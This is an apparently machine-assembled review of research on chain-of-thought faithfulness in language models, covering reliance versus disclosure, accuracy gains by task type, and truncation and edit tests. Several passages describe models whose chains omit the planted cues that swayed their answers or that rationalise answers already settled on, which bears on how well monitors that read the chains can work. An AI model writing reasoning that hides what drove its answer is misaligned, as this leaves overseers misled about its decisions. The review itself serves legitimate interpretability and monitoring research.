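# Faithfulness of chain-of-thought reasoning outside mathematics and logic, and whether it can be trained

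## What faithful reasoning means, and for which kinds of task

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a large language model writes before its final answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which that text reflects the process that actually produced the answer. The chain can differ from that process because the model generates both the chain and the answer through layers of numerical operations that the reader never sees. Much of the research on chains uses mathematics, but people also ask models whether a remark was hurtful, what a symptom might mean or how a story should go on, and the chain looks just as much like an explanation in those cases.

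Many researchers treat a chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods and estimated that 21.7% base a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did. The overall figure is rough because a language model sorted the papers from excerpts, though the team also checked the medical, legal and robotics papers by hand.

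### How models come to write a chain

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, some intermediate steps and an answer, and the model answered a new question in the same pattern. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three; the steps are 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. Another asks whether a pear would sink in water, and the steps compare the density of a pear with that of water. Wei and colleagues avoided the word "explanation" partly because explanations usually come after an answer. They suggested that a chain of thought gives some indication of how the model might have reached its answer, but added that nobody yet knew how to characterise the underlying computation fully.

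Three kinds of model recur in the studies. The first, instruction-tuned models, are ordinary chat models trained on example responses and human feedback. They write a chain of thought when the prompt asks for one, and often by default when a question looks like a reasoning problem.

Reasoning models write long chains because such chains earned more reward during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this process for DeepSeek's own models. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and an automatic checker rewarded correct final answers and the use of tags around the reasoning. Training then increased the probability of responses that scored above the group's average. The reward placed no constraint on what the reasoning contained. Over training, the chains grew longer and came to include checking and backtracking. The version released as R1 went through further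 stages, which added rewards for keeping the chain in one language and, near the end, for responses that suit human preferences. None of these rewards was based on whether the chain matched the computation behind the answer.

Distilled models are smaller models that developers fine-tune on chains of thought and answers from a stronger reasoning model. They learn to reproduce the text of that model's reasoning.

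### Faithful, plausible, correct

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the distinction that most later work depends on. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the prediction. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, because a reader who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, but would learn nothing about how the system decides.

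Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains. Of the chains that ended in a correct answer, the experts judged 605 faithful and 185 unfaithful. Of those that ended in a wrong answer, they judged 189 faithful and 204 unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg would object to this method because the experts were reading the text for signs such as skipped steps, and Shen and colleagues concede that the model's real reasoning path can't be observed. The counts are therefore better evidence of how the chains read than of how the model reached its answers.

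Jacovi and Goldberg also urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. They thought explanations might be faithful enough for some tasks and not for others, which is the possibility this report examines.

### Reliance and disclosure

The phrase "reflects what produced the answer" conflates two properties. Reliance means that the answer depends on the written steps, so changing the steps changes the answer. Disclosure means that the chain of thought mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

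Suppose a user asks whether a colleague was rude to leave a dinner party without saying goodbye to the host, and adds, "It seemed fine to me." The model answers "not rude", but would have answered "rude" without that last remark, so the hint changed the answer. The chain of thought could relate to the hint's influence in any of four ways.

| | The chain names the hint | The chain leaves the hint out |
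|---|---|---|
| **The answer relies on the chain** | The chain calls the exit impolite on its face, then gives weight to the user's view because the user was there. Delete that step and the answer becomes "rude". | The hint leads the model to write about a babysitter and a late train. Delete these excuses and the answer becomes "rude". |
| **The answer does not rely on the chain** | The chain reports that the user's view decides the matter. Delete the whole chain and the answer is still "not rude". | The chain discusses dinner-party manners in general. Delete it and the answer is still "not rude". |

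Which property matters depends on the reader. Someone who checks an answer by checking its steps needs reliance. A monitor, meaning a person or a second model that reads chains to find out what influenced an answer, mainly needs disclosure.

The mixed cases seem to occur in practice. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. They kept the questions where the model switched to that option, and tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of the chain. In a small distilled model answering commonsense questions, chains that did not mention the cue often still raised the probability of the cued answer gradually. In a reasoning model answering graduate science questions, the probability was high before the chain began and stayed high,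 even when the chain acknowledged the cue. This second pattern is weaker evidence than a deletion would be, because it shows that the answer was available before the chain but does not show whether a different chain would have changed it.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) complicates the idea of reliance by pointing out that a model may be constrained by a chain it doesn't need. For example, the model could answer the dinner-party question well without a chain, but still follow one that someone has edited to argue the opposite.

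A chain of thought is a post-hoc rationalisation when the model writes it to justify an answer it had already settled on. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that models do this because re-deriving an answer they are already confident in wastes limited computation, and because a confident first answer may be more reliable than a chain that contains a mistake. Shen and colleagues count every such chain as unfaithful. In the terms used here, it fails on reliance, and whether it also fails on disclosure depends on what it mentions.

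Writers on the subject use "faithful" for either property, which accounts for some of their disagreements. Barez and colleagues require more than either property alone. In their definition, the steps must be relevant to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, they must cover every critical cause, though not every internal operation, and the reasoning must be sound. The soundness condition is hard to justify. They call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also grant that a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning faithfully. That seems right, and a chain that shows a model deferring to a foolish hint is useful to a monitor.

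### A formal version

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, restate the idea in terms of a prompt P, a chain C and an answer A. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt bears on the answer should travel from P through C to A. The alternative is a shortcut from P straight to A. They set three conditions:

- **Sufficiency**: H(A | C) is low. This is the entropy of the answer given the chain, that is, how uncertain a reader remains about the answer after reading the chain.
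- **Completeness**: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. This is the conditional mutual information, equal to H(A | C) − H(A | P, C), and it measures how much the prompt still adds for a reader who has the chain.
- **Necessity**: A depends causally on C. Transcripts alone cannot establish it; somebody has to alter the chain and see what the answer does.

If a chain weighs up the dinner party but leaves both verdicts equally likely, H(A | C) is one bit. If the prompt, with its hint, determines the answer, H(A | P, C) is zero. The prompt then adds one bit of information about the answer, so sufficiency and completeness both fail.

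Jia and colleagues call the three conditions logically independent, and it is easy to construct examples that separate most of them. A chain that ends "so it was not rude" is sufficient and can be complete, but it is not necessary if the model took its answer directly from the hint, because deleting the chain would change nothing. If a model picked its verdict at random regardless of what it had read, its chain would be trivially complete, since the prompt could add nothing, but neither sufficient nor necessary. A chain may also be necessary but incomplete, if rewriting it changes the answer but the hint also affects the answer directly. Such a chain may be insufficient too.

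If the chain C leaves no uncertainty about the answer A, the prompt P can add no information about it, because the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) cannot exceed the entropy H(A | C). Perfect sufficiency therefore implies completeness, provided that both are defined on the same probabilities. In the measurements of Jia and colleagues, those probabilities may differ, because an outside model reads the chain to measure sufficiency.

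Completeness in this sense is also weaker than disclosure. In the earlier example of the babysitter and the late train, the excuses determine the answer, the prompt adds nothing once they are written down, and deleting them changes the verdict. All three conditions hold, yet the chain does not mention the hint. The formal scheme captures whether the answer passes through the chain, but a researcher has to check separately whether the chain names what shaped it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) likewise distinguishes a chain that mediates the answer from one that omits influential information in the prompt.

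### Three kinds of task

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies where chains of thought improve accuracy, but it also gives a usable definition of "symbolic". A problem is symbolic if it can be grounded in a widely agreed formal system that is natural for it, so that someone can translate the question into an expression and give it to a solver. The calculation 12 × 4 qualifies, as does an example from Wei and colleagues in which a coin starts heads up, one person flips it, another does not, and the model has to say which side is showing.

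Soft-reasoning tasks have a checkable answer but require common sense or careful reading. As an example of a non-symbolic problem, Sprague and colleagues ask where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. One could write this problem in logical predicates or simulate it, but no agreed framework exists for doing either.

Open-ended tasks, such as consoling a friend or writing the first page of a novel, have many acceptable outputs and are awkward to study. Sprague and colleagues note that the chain is hard to separate from the answer in free-form responses. To test such responses, they had to tell the model to write a plan first, and they then judged only what followed it. Reliance on the chain is also harder to define, because if two runs on the same prompt give different stories anyway, a different story after an edit to the plan does not show that the edit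 mattered.

These kinds of task overlap. Sprague and colleagues describe a spectrum and place MuSR, a set of puzzles that includes murder mysteries, on it. A logical rule identifies the murderer as whoever had motive, means and opportunity, but deciding from the story whether a jealous cousin had a motive takes ordinary understanding of people. The pear question is soft but includes a comparison of two numbers. The dinner party question falls between soft and open-ended because the answer is yes or no, but sensible people may disagree about which.

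### One common claim, or two

The common claim that chains of thought are faithful on symbolic tasks but not elsewhere combines two claims. The first is that answers rely on the chain in symbolic tasks but not in soft or open-ended ones. The second is that chains disclose what influenced the answer in symbolic tasks but not in other tasks.

A plausible mechanism for the claim about reliance is that each written line in a long calculation can hold a result that the next line uses. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier studies finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. But whether a model needs written reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task as well as its subject. For example, a model can give the square root of 144 from memory, whatever steps it writes, while a hard question about a story may require it to work through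 the answer in writing.

That mechanism does not ensure that a model discloses what influenced its answer. Barez and colleagues imagine a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, in a prompt that also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". Even though the task is purely symbolic, the model may reason correctly towards 30, then copy 32 into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the number came from. They list as an open problem which tasks make a model's answer depend on its chain of thought, and whether this can be predicted for a whole task or only question by question.

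## Accuracy with and without written reasoning

The simplest way to test whether a model needs its chain of thought is to ask it the same questions with and without written reasoning. Symbolic tasks differ from other tasks in these comparisons, and a common explanation is that the model can't reach the answer to a symbolic task without writing out the steps, while in other tasks it often has the answer before it writes anything.

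Sprague and colleagues supplied the standard evidence in 2024. They searched the papers of three conferences held that year and found 110 that reported results both with and without a chain, which gave 1,218 comparisons. On average, chains added 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8 with a chain and 56.1 without. The team also ran 20 datasets on 14 models of its own choice, with these average accuracies:

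| Type of task | Direct answer (%) | With a chain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Multi-step reading and puzzles | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

Much of the gain from written reasoning on knowledge questions came from those involving mathematics. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

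Chains did, however, help 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts (such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"), and 6 of them on the MuSR puzzles. Gains also varied between models, which the averages don't show. On multi-step reading and puzzles, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.0% for GPT-4o and from 67.6% to 75.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but barely changed for the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

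To find the source of the gain on symbolic tasks, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. In one mathematics problem, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly objects that this overstates the number by 20%. Planning means writing down that 1.2 times the true number is 48, and execution means working out that the number is 40. The models first wrote a plan as a short program or a set of logical formulas. They then either answered straight from the plan, worked through it in writing, or passed it to an external solver. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for less than half of the gain. Working through the steps in writing accounted for more, and the external solver usually did best of all. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by letting the model write down intermediate results.

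### Why long calculations have to be written down

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can run many operations in parallel, but only a limited number can run in sequence before the model outputs the next token. To continue a longer calculation, the model has to write out intermediate steps as tokens and feed them back into the first layer.

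Suppose someone rearranges five cards a hundred times and asks a model for the final order. Each rearrangement starts from the order the previous one left. The model might track a few rearrangements in a single pass, but for a long series it needs to write down the order as it goes.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much each amount of writing adds. Their results depend on the number of written steps relative to the length n of the input:

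- **No steps**: the transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can handle however long the input gets.
- **About log n steps**: this adds little, and problems such as deciding whether two points in a directed graph are connected stay out of reach.
- **About n steps**: the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one by one and updates a limited memory. Tracking the five cards is a task of this kind.
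- **A polynomial number of steps**: the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The proofs use a slightly idealised transformer, and the limits on what it can do without a chain depend on conjectures that are widely believed but unproven. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It shows that a transformer of constant depth can, with T written steps, solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. In its experiments, chains greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, especially in models with few layers.

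These results establish what some transformer could do with a chain. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what any given transformer can do without its chain, however its developers trained it. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. A transformer whose chain is replaced with filler tokens or a restatement of the question can't exceed that ceiling. For a problem equivalent to tracking certain rearrangements of five objects, the ceiling is chance accuracy. Small transformers trained to write out the running result solved this problem at every length tested, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain.

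The argument is convincing for long serial problems, but it doesn't extend to everything people call reasoning. The theorems concern inputs that keep getting longer, so a model may still be able to solve a short problem in one pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates the longest sequence of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a model could perform between one readable token and the next. Its upper bound for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, is 11,662. The model probably can't use all of those operations well, but short problems need far fewer.

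The argument also depends on models continuing to pass their intermediate results through words. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a similar measure of depth has grown only slowly across open-weight models. They cite OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But some proposed architectures feed numerical states back into the model instead of words, which would allow long calculations that nobody can read.

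No one has calculated the ceiling for a commonsense dataset. The theory explains why a chain of thought is sometimes necessary, but it can't show that questions about manners or motives never need one.

### Thinking modes on non-symbolic tasks

Sprague and colleagues prompted models to write chains of thought. Many newer models have a thinking mode, trained by reinforcement learning, that users can switch on or off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

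Outside symbolic tasks, written reasoning improves accuracy most on factual recall. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave models factual questions to answer from memory. With thinking, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. Part of the rise came from GPT-5 answering more questions. The researchers told it to say "I don't know" when unsure, and without thinking it declined to answer 75% of the FRAMES questions. But GPT-5 mini, which had no such instruction, improved from 15.0% to 22.1% on SimpleQA even though it declined to answer far more questions with thinking.

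Some FRAMES questions involve a calculation, such as who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. SimpleQA is a better counterexample to the common account, because recalling the year of an award involves no calculation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some thinking helps a model retrieve information that it may hold but fail to use when it answers immediately. Further thinking added little, as expected if reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never learned. When o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, its accuracy hardly changed. The initial gain also varied by model, with Claude Sonnet 4 gaining only 2.9 points on SimpleQA and Qwen3-8B losing half a point.

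Results on understanding people are mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same series on questions about what characters believe or intend. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, worse in every pairing on ToMATO, and worse in most comparisons on a third benchmark. Each comparison is between two separate models, not one model with and without reasoning, so differences in training may explain some of these results.

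*Task Complexity Matters* (2026) reports that in sentiment analysis, reasoning lowered scores in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, but in only 14% of comparisons on recognising complex emotions.

A similar pattern appears when models judge the quality of other models' responses. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), the thinking and non-thinking modes were both correct on 93.43% of ordinary chat examples, which left little for thinking to improve. The thinking mode was correct and the non-thinking mode wrong on 22.53% of harder chat examples, compared with 16.58% of examples in the "reasoning" category.

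Conversely, written reasoning may not help with a symbolic task that the model can already do. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the characters of a string, such as checking whether it is a palindrome. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same with and without thinking on four tasks that it nearly always got right, and thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at palindromes.

### Difficulty and the number of possible answers

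Difficulty seems to explain many of these results better than subject matter does. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, tested four open models on nine datasets covering mathematics, logic and commonsense. Chains helped most in mathematics and least in commonsense, as Sprague and colleagues had found. The team then sampled ten answers to each question without a chain, and sorted the questions into five levels by how often the models got them right. Chains helped on the hardest levels across task types, but added little or did harm on the easiest. The mathematics datasets contained more hard questions and fewer easy ones than the commonsense datasets.

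The method exaggerates this pattern somewhat, because scores can hardly fall on questions the model has just failed ten times or rise on questions it has always got right. Even so, the result fits the comparisons of thinking modes, where scores improved on hard chat judgements but not on easy string operations.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the question Q reduces the model's uncertainty about the text of the chain C, written H(C) − H(C | Q). The reduction was largest for commonsense questions and smallest for mathematics. They conclude that commonsense chains add less new information. This is plausible but doesn't strictly follow, because a chain can share a lot of content with the question and still add to it.

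Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) offer a different explanation in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* They treat a question as a choice among N possible answers, and argue that the error of a direct choice grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d measures how many dimensions the inputs vary in. A chain breaks the choice into n smaller ones with m₁, m₂, …, mₙ options, where m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ = N. Its error is at most proportional to the sum m₁^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d).

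With d = 2, the exponent is 1, so choosing directly among 1,000 answers gives an error proportional to 1,000, while three choices among ten give 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. With four possible answers, a direct choice gives 4 and two yes-or-no steps give 2 + 2, so splitting the choice doesn't reduce the error. When there are only a few options at each step, extra thinking increases the predicted error. Multiple-choice questions about everyday life offer few answers, so on this theory the small gains on such questions may come from the format of the test as well as its subject.

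However, the number of possible final answers can't be the only factor. A model asked whether a hundred rearrangements return the five cards to their original order only has to answer yes or no, but it still has to keep track of the cards.

Nadgir and colleagues restrict their theory to what psychologists call convergent tasks, such as mathematics, logic and programming, in which a large variety of prompts leads to a limited set of valid answers. In divergent tasks such as creative writing, acceptable answers may be as varied as the prompts, and there may be no definite tree of choices to work through. The theory therefore does not cover whether a plan improves a story. There is also little experimental evidence, though Sprague and colleagues saw only a mild improvement when models planned free-form responses first.

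### From accuracy to faithfulness

Chains of thought can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy, because accuracy is an average and changes in opposite directions cancel out. If chains correct 10% of a model's answers and spoil another 10%, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the answers have changed. Unchanged accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the answers didn't depend on the chains and that the chains were post-hoc rationalisations.

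The difference in accuracy gives only the minimum share of answers that written reasoning changed. The largest gain that Sprague and colleagues measured on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 66.9 points, so written reasoning must have changed at least two-thirds of the answers in that case. The average gain on commonsense questions was 0.9 points, which is compatible with written reasoning having almost no influence or a great deal.

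In recall experiments by Zhao and colleagues, thinking changed Qwen3-8B's responses to almost half of the SimpleQA questions but left its accuracy about the same. The model got 3.8% of questions right without thinking and 3.3% with it. Its wrong answers fell from 77.1% to 30.0% because it declined to answer much more often.

Written reasoning can also make an answer worse. Asked when a computer scientist received a certain award, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer after a short chain of thought. With more reasoning, it tentatively suggested 2005, made up memories of a list that confirmed the date, and answered 2005. The correct year was 1993. The guess seems to have led to the wrong answer, though comparing two runs can't prove it.

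Li and colleagues tested more directly whether chains are least faithful where they help least. They checked by hand whether right chains led to right answers and wrong chains to wrong ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, mismatches were more common in logic than in commonsense, where chains help least. In 50 examples from each dataset, they counted 7 and 17 mismatches in two logic datasets, and 2 and 0 in two commonsense datasets. All the logic mismatches were wrong chains followed by right answers.

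This undermines the simple inference, but it doesn't show that commonsense chains are faithful, because a model that settles on an answer and then writes a justification will usually produce a chain that agrees with the answer. The mismatches between chain and answer in logic are more informative. They suggest that the answer did not come from the written argument, although a wrong chain can also end in a right answer by luck when there are only two or three options.

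A chain may be truthful even when the model knows the answer in advance. Suppose a model answers that a pear would float because it has often read that pears float. If its chain states this familiar fact, it discloses the source of the answer. If the chain instead compares the density of a pear with that of water, it gives a good argument that played no part in the answer. The model would have given the same answer without either chain, so neither changes accuracy.

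A large gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee disclosure either. He and colleagues point out that their theorems don't require the chain to be faithful or readable.

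## Tests that cut or alter the written steps

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by changing the chain and asking for the answer again. These ablation tests don't measure whether the chain discloses what influenced the answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set out four tests that later studies have reused. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, added a fifth. Suppose a model has written four sentences about the dinner party: guests normally thank the host, the colleague left without a word, his babysitter had just called with an emergency, so he was not rude. The tests would treat this chain as follows:

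- **Truncation**: The researcher deletes everything after, say, the second sentence and asks for an answer at once. If the model still answers "not rude", it apparently did not need the babysitter.
- **Inserted mistake**: A language model rewrites one sentence so that it is wrong, for example by moving the babysitter's call to the previous day. The original model continues from the altered sentence and then answers.
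- **Paraphrase**: A language model rewords the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, and the original model continues. If accuracy drops, the exact wording may have carried information that a reader can't see.
- **Filler**: The researcher replaces the whole chain with rows of dots. If accuracy holds up, the model benefits from the extra computation that more tokens allow, whatever the tokens are.
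- **Thought injection**: The researcher inserts a thought that the model never wrote, such as "I should avoid criticising anyone", and lets the model carry on reasoning.

In the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues cut each chain after each sentence in turn and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as with the full chain. They summarised the resulting curve by the area over it, with a larger area meaning that the model relied more on the chain.

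In an invented example, a model answers two sets of questions. On the first set, after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the chain, it gives the same answer as with the full chain 40%, 55%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the time. If straight lines join these points, the average heights of the four stretches are 47.5%, 62.5%, 80% and 95%, which gives 71.25% overall. The area over the curve is the remaining 28.75%, or about 0.29. On the second set, the figures are 88%, 92%, 95%, 98% and 100%, and the area is about 0.05. For 88% of the questions in this set, the model could have given its final answer before writing any of the chain.

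### Reliance across eight tasks

Lanham and colleagues tested a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice datasets. It wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences per chain.

| Dataset | Content | Area over curve, truncation | Area over curve, mistakes | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
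| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | Exam questions on many subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how an everyday text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC (Challenge) | Harder school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
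| ARC (Easy) | Easier school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The two tests rank the datasets almost identically. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three school science datasets. Algebra and logic rank highest, which fits the common claim about symbolic tasks. Lanham and colleagues considered two explanations. The model may have needed the chain because it was bad at these questions without one, or it may be clearer in a logical argument that the conclusion has to follow from the steps.

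The chain's effect on accuracy was a poor predictor of how much answers depended on it. On LogiQA, the chain added only one point of accuracy, but the area over the curve was the second largest. On HellaSwag, the chain lowered accuracy by almost five points, but answers depended on it about as much as on MMLU, where accuracy rose.

Filler dots did not increase accuracy, and paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals. For this model, the benefit seems to have come from the content of the chain rather than from extra computation or a code hidden in the wording.

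To compare models of different sizes, the team used a measure that needs less computation, which was how often a model's answer with the full chain differed from its answer with no chain. On seven of the eight datasets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On six of them, it changed its answer more often than models of any other size, including the smaller ones, which gained little or no accuracy from chains.

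In addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, answers also depended less on the chain as the models grew and as the sums became easier. Addition is purely symbolic, so this suggests that reliance on the chain depends mainly on how hard the task is for the model.

### Reliance and ability

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, objected that this measure may largely reflect ability. Xin (2026) summarises their findings in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* They repeated the comparison in three families of models and corrected for each model's preference for particular answer choices. A weak model that always favours option A will give the same answer with and without a chain, so the original measure counts its chain as unused. After the correction, small models looked far less unfaithful, but accuracy still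 accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the measure (R² = 0.74).

Some of this connection follows from arithmetic. On ARC (Easy), the model in Lanham's study was right 96% of the time both with and without a chain. The two answers must therefore have been right, and so identical, at least 92% of the time, which means the chain could have changed at most 8% of the answers. A low score on such a dataset is weak evidence of how the model uses its chains. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the low score on OpenBookQA. Accuracy in the two conditions was 82% and 84%, so the chain could have changed up to 34% of the answers, but it changed fewer than 10%.

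Another problem with the natural datasets is that nobody knows what the correct response to an altered step would be. Xin avoided this with a task in which every intermediate state is known. Four letters sit in four numbered boxes, and the model has to say where they are after 2 to 24 swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement with a different valid one and let the model continue.

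For example, suppose the boxes start as A, B, C, D. Swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives B, A, C, D, and then swapping boxes 2 and 3 gives B, C, A, D. If someone changes the written arrangement after the first swap to D, A, C, B, a model that relies on it will end with D, C, A, B. A model that ignores it and works from the original question will end with B, C, A, D.

Xin tested 25 open-weight models, including several training checkpoints and one compressed copy. In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the edited step 16–18% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% at 14 billion. The Gemma and Llama families showed the same rise. Without a chain of thought, every capable model performed at chance on problems with four or more swaps.

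Larger models followed the edit more often, but across all 25 models, following the edit also correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.99) with getting the original steps right. Xin therefore looked only at problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the point of the edit, and larger models still followed the edit more often. Xin concludes that small models' answers depend less on their steps than large models' answers do, even when the steps are correct.

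The 0.6-billion-parameter models seem to have made mistakes in the remaining swaps rather than ignored the chain. They returned to the true arrangement only 3–4% of the time, and far more often ended with an arrangement that matched neither the edited line nor the original problem. The result for the large models is much clearer, because they almost always carried the edit through to the answer.

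This appears to contradict Lanham's finding that larger models rely less on their chains. Xin attributes the difference to whether the model can do the task without writing out steps. When a larger model can answer a school science question directly, it doesn't need the chain. None of Xin's models could track four swaps without writing, so the written arrangement was the only record of the calculation, and the more capable models used it more accurately. Lanham's addition results fit this account, because the model also relied less on its chain as the sums became easier for it.

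Xin also expects larger models to eventually rely less on short chains, if they get better at solving short problems without them. On problems with only two swaps, the accuracy of the post-trained Qwen3 models without a chain rose from 9% at the smallest size to 58% at the largest. Xin has not shown that reliance falls, and the study covers only one task, models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with its thinking mode switched off.

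### Commonsense, reading and science questions

Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied mostly soft-reasoning tasks, where chains of thought had seemed to matter least. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions: CSQA (everyday common sense), StrategyQA, the MuSR puzzles, questions from the LSAT (the admission test for American law schools) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They tested eight models, of which three were instruction-tuned, two were reasoning models and three were distilled.

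The team asked each model for an answer before it wrote its chain of thought, then tracked its confidence in its final answer after each step. Flat confidence suggests that the model had already settled on the answer, while rising confidence suggests that the steps were influencing its answer.

Distilled models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models. When reasoning models changed an answer, they were more likely than instruction-tuned models to be correcting a mistake. Confidence usually stayed flat in instruction-tuned models, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA, and rose clearly in distilled models. Of the two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B often had flat confidence, while QwQ-32B's confidence moved more even when its answer did not change.

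The 65% figure probably overstates how much commonsense questions require written reasoning. Without a chain, the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 19% on CSQA, which is about chance with five options. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size and family, scored 87%. The distilled model is unlikely to lack common sense, since it scored 86% on LSAT reading questions without a chain. Its answers do depend on its chains, but this may be because its developers fine-tuned it on responses that always began with a long chain, which could have left it bad at answering some kinds of question without one.

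The 24% for reasoning models combines very different results for different types of question. On CSQA, the chain changed their accuracy by three points at most. On the analytical reasoning part of the LSAT, it raised Qwen3-32B from 32% to 89% and QwQ-32B from 40% to 93%, so it must have changed more than half of the answers. These questions ask how to arrange people or events under a list of rules, which makes them close to symbolic. Reliance on the chain was therefore strongest for the questions in the collection least like everyday judgement.

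Lewis-Lim and colleagues also noticed that distilled models' confidence often jumped near the end of the chain, frequently at the last step. They take this to mean that the model needed the entire chain, but the jump may simply come from the model stating its answer. Lanham and colleagues observed that their model almost always stated its answer in the final steps, and a sentence that does this will raise the answer's probability even if nothing before it mattered.

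Evidence is mixed on how much late steps affect the answer. Xin reports that *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that corrupting a single step had little effect on the model's confidence in its answer when the step came late. In Lanham's truncation test on algebra, however, the model rarely reached its final answer before the last two steps. The difference in method may explain part of this. Truncation removes everything after the cut, while corrupting one late step leaves the earlier results in place for the model to use instead.

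In the team's experiments with planted cues, the smaller distilled models' chains often led them to the cued answer without mentioning the cue. Confidence rose in much the same way whether or not the chain mentioned it.

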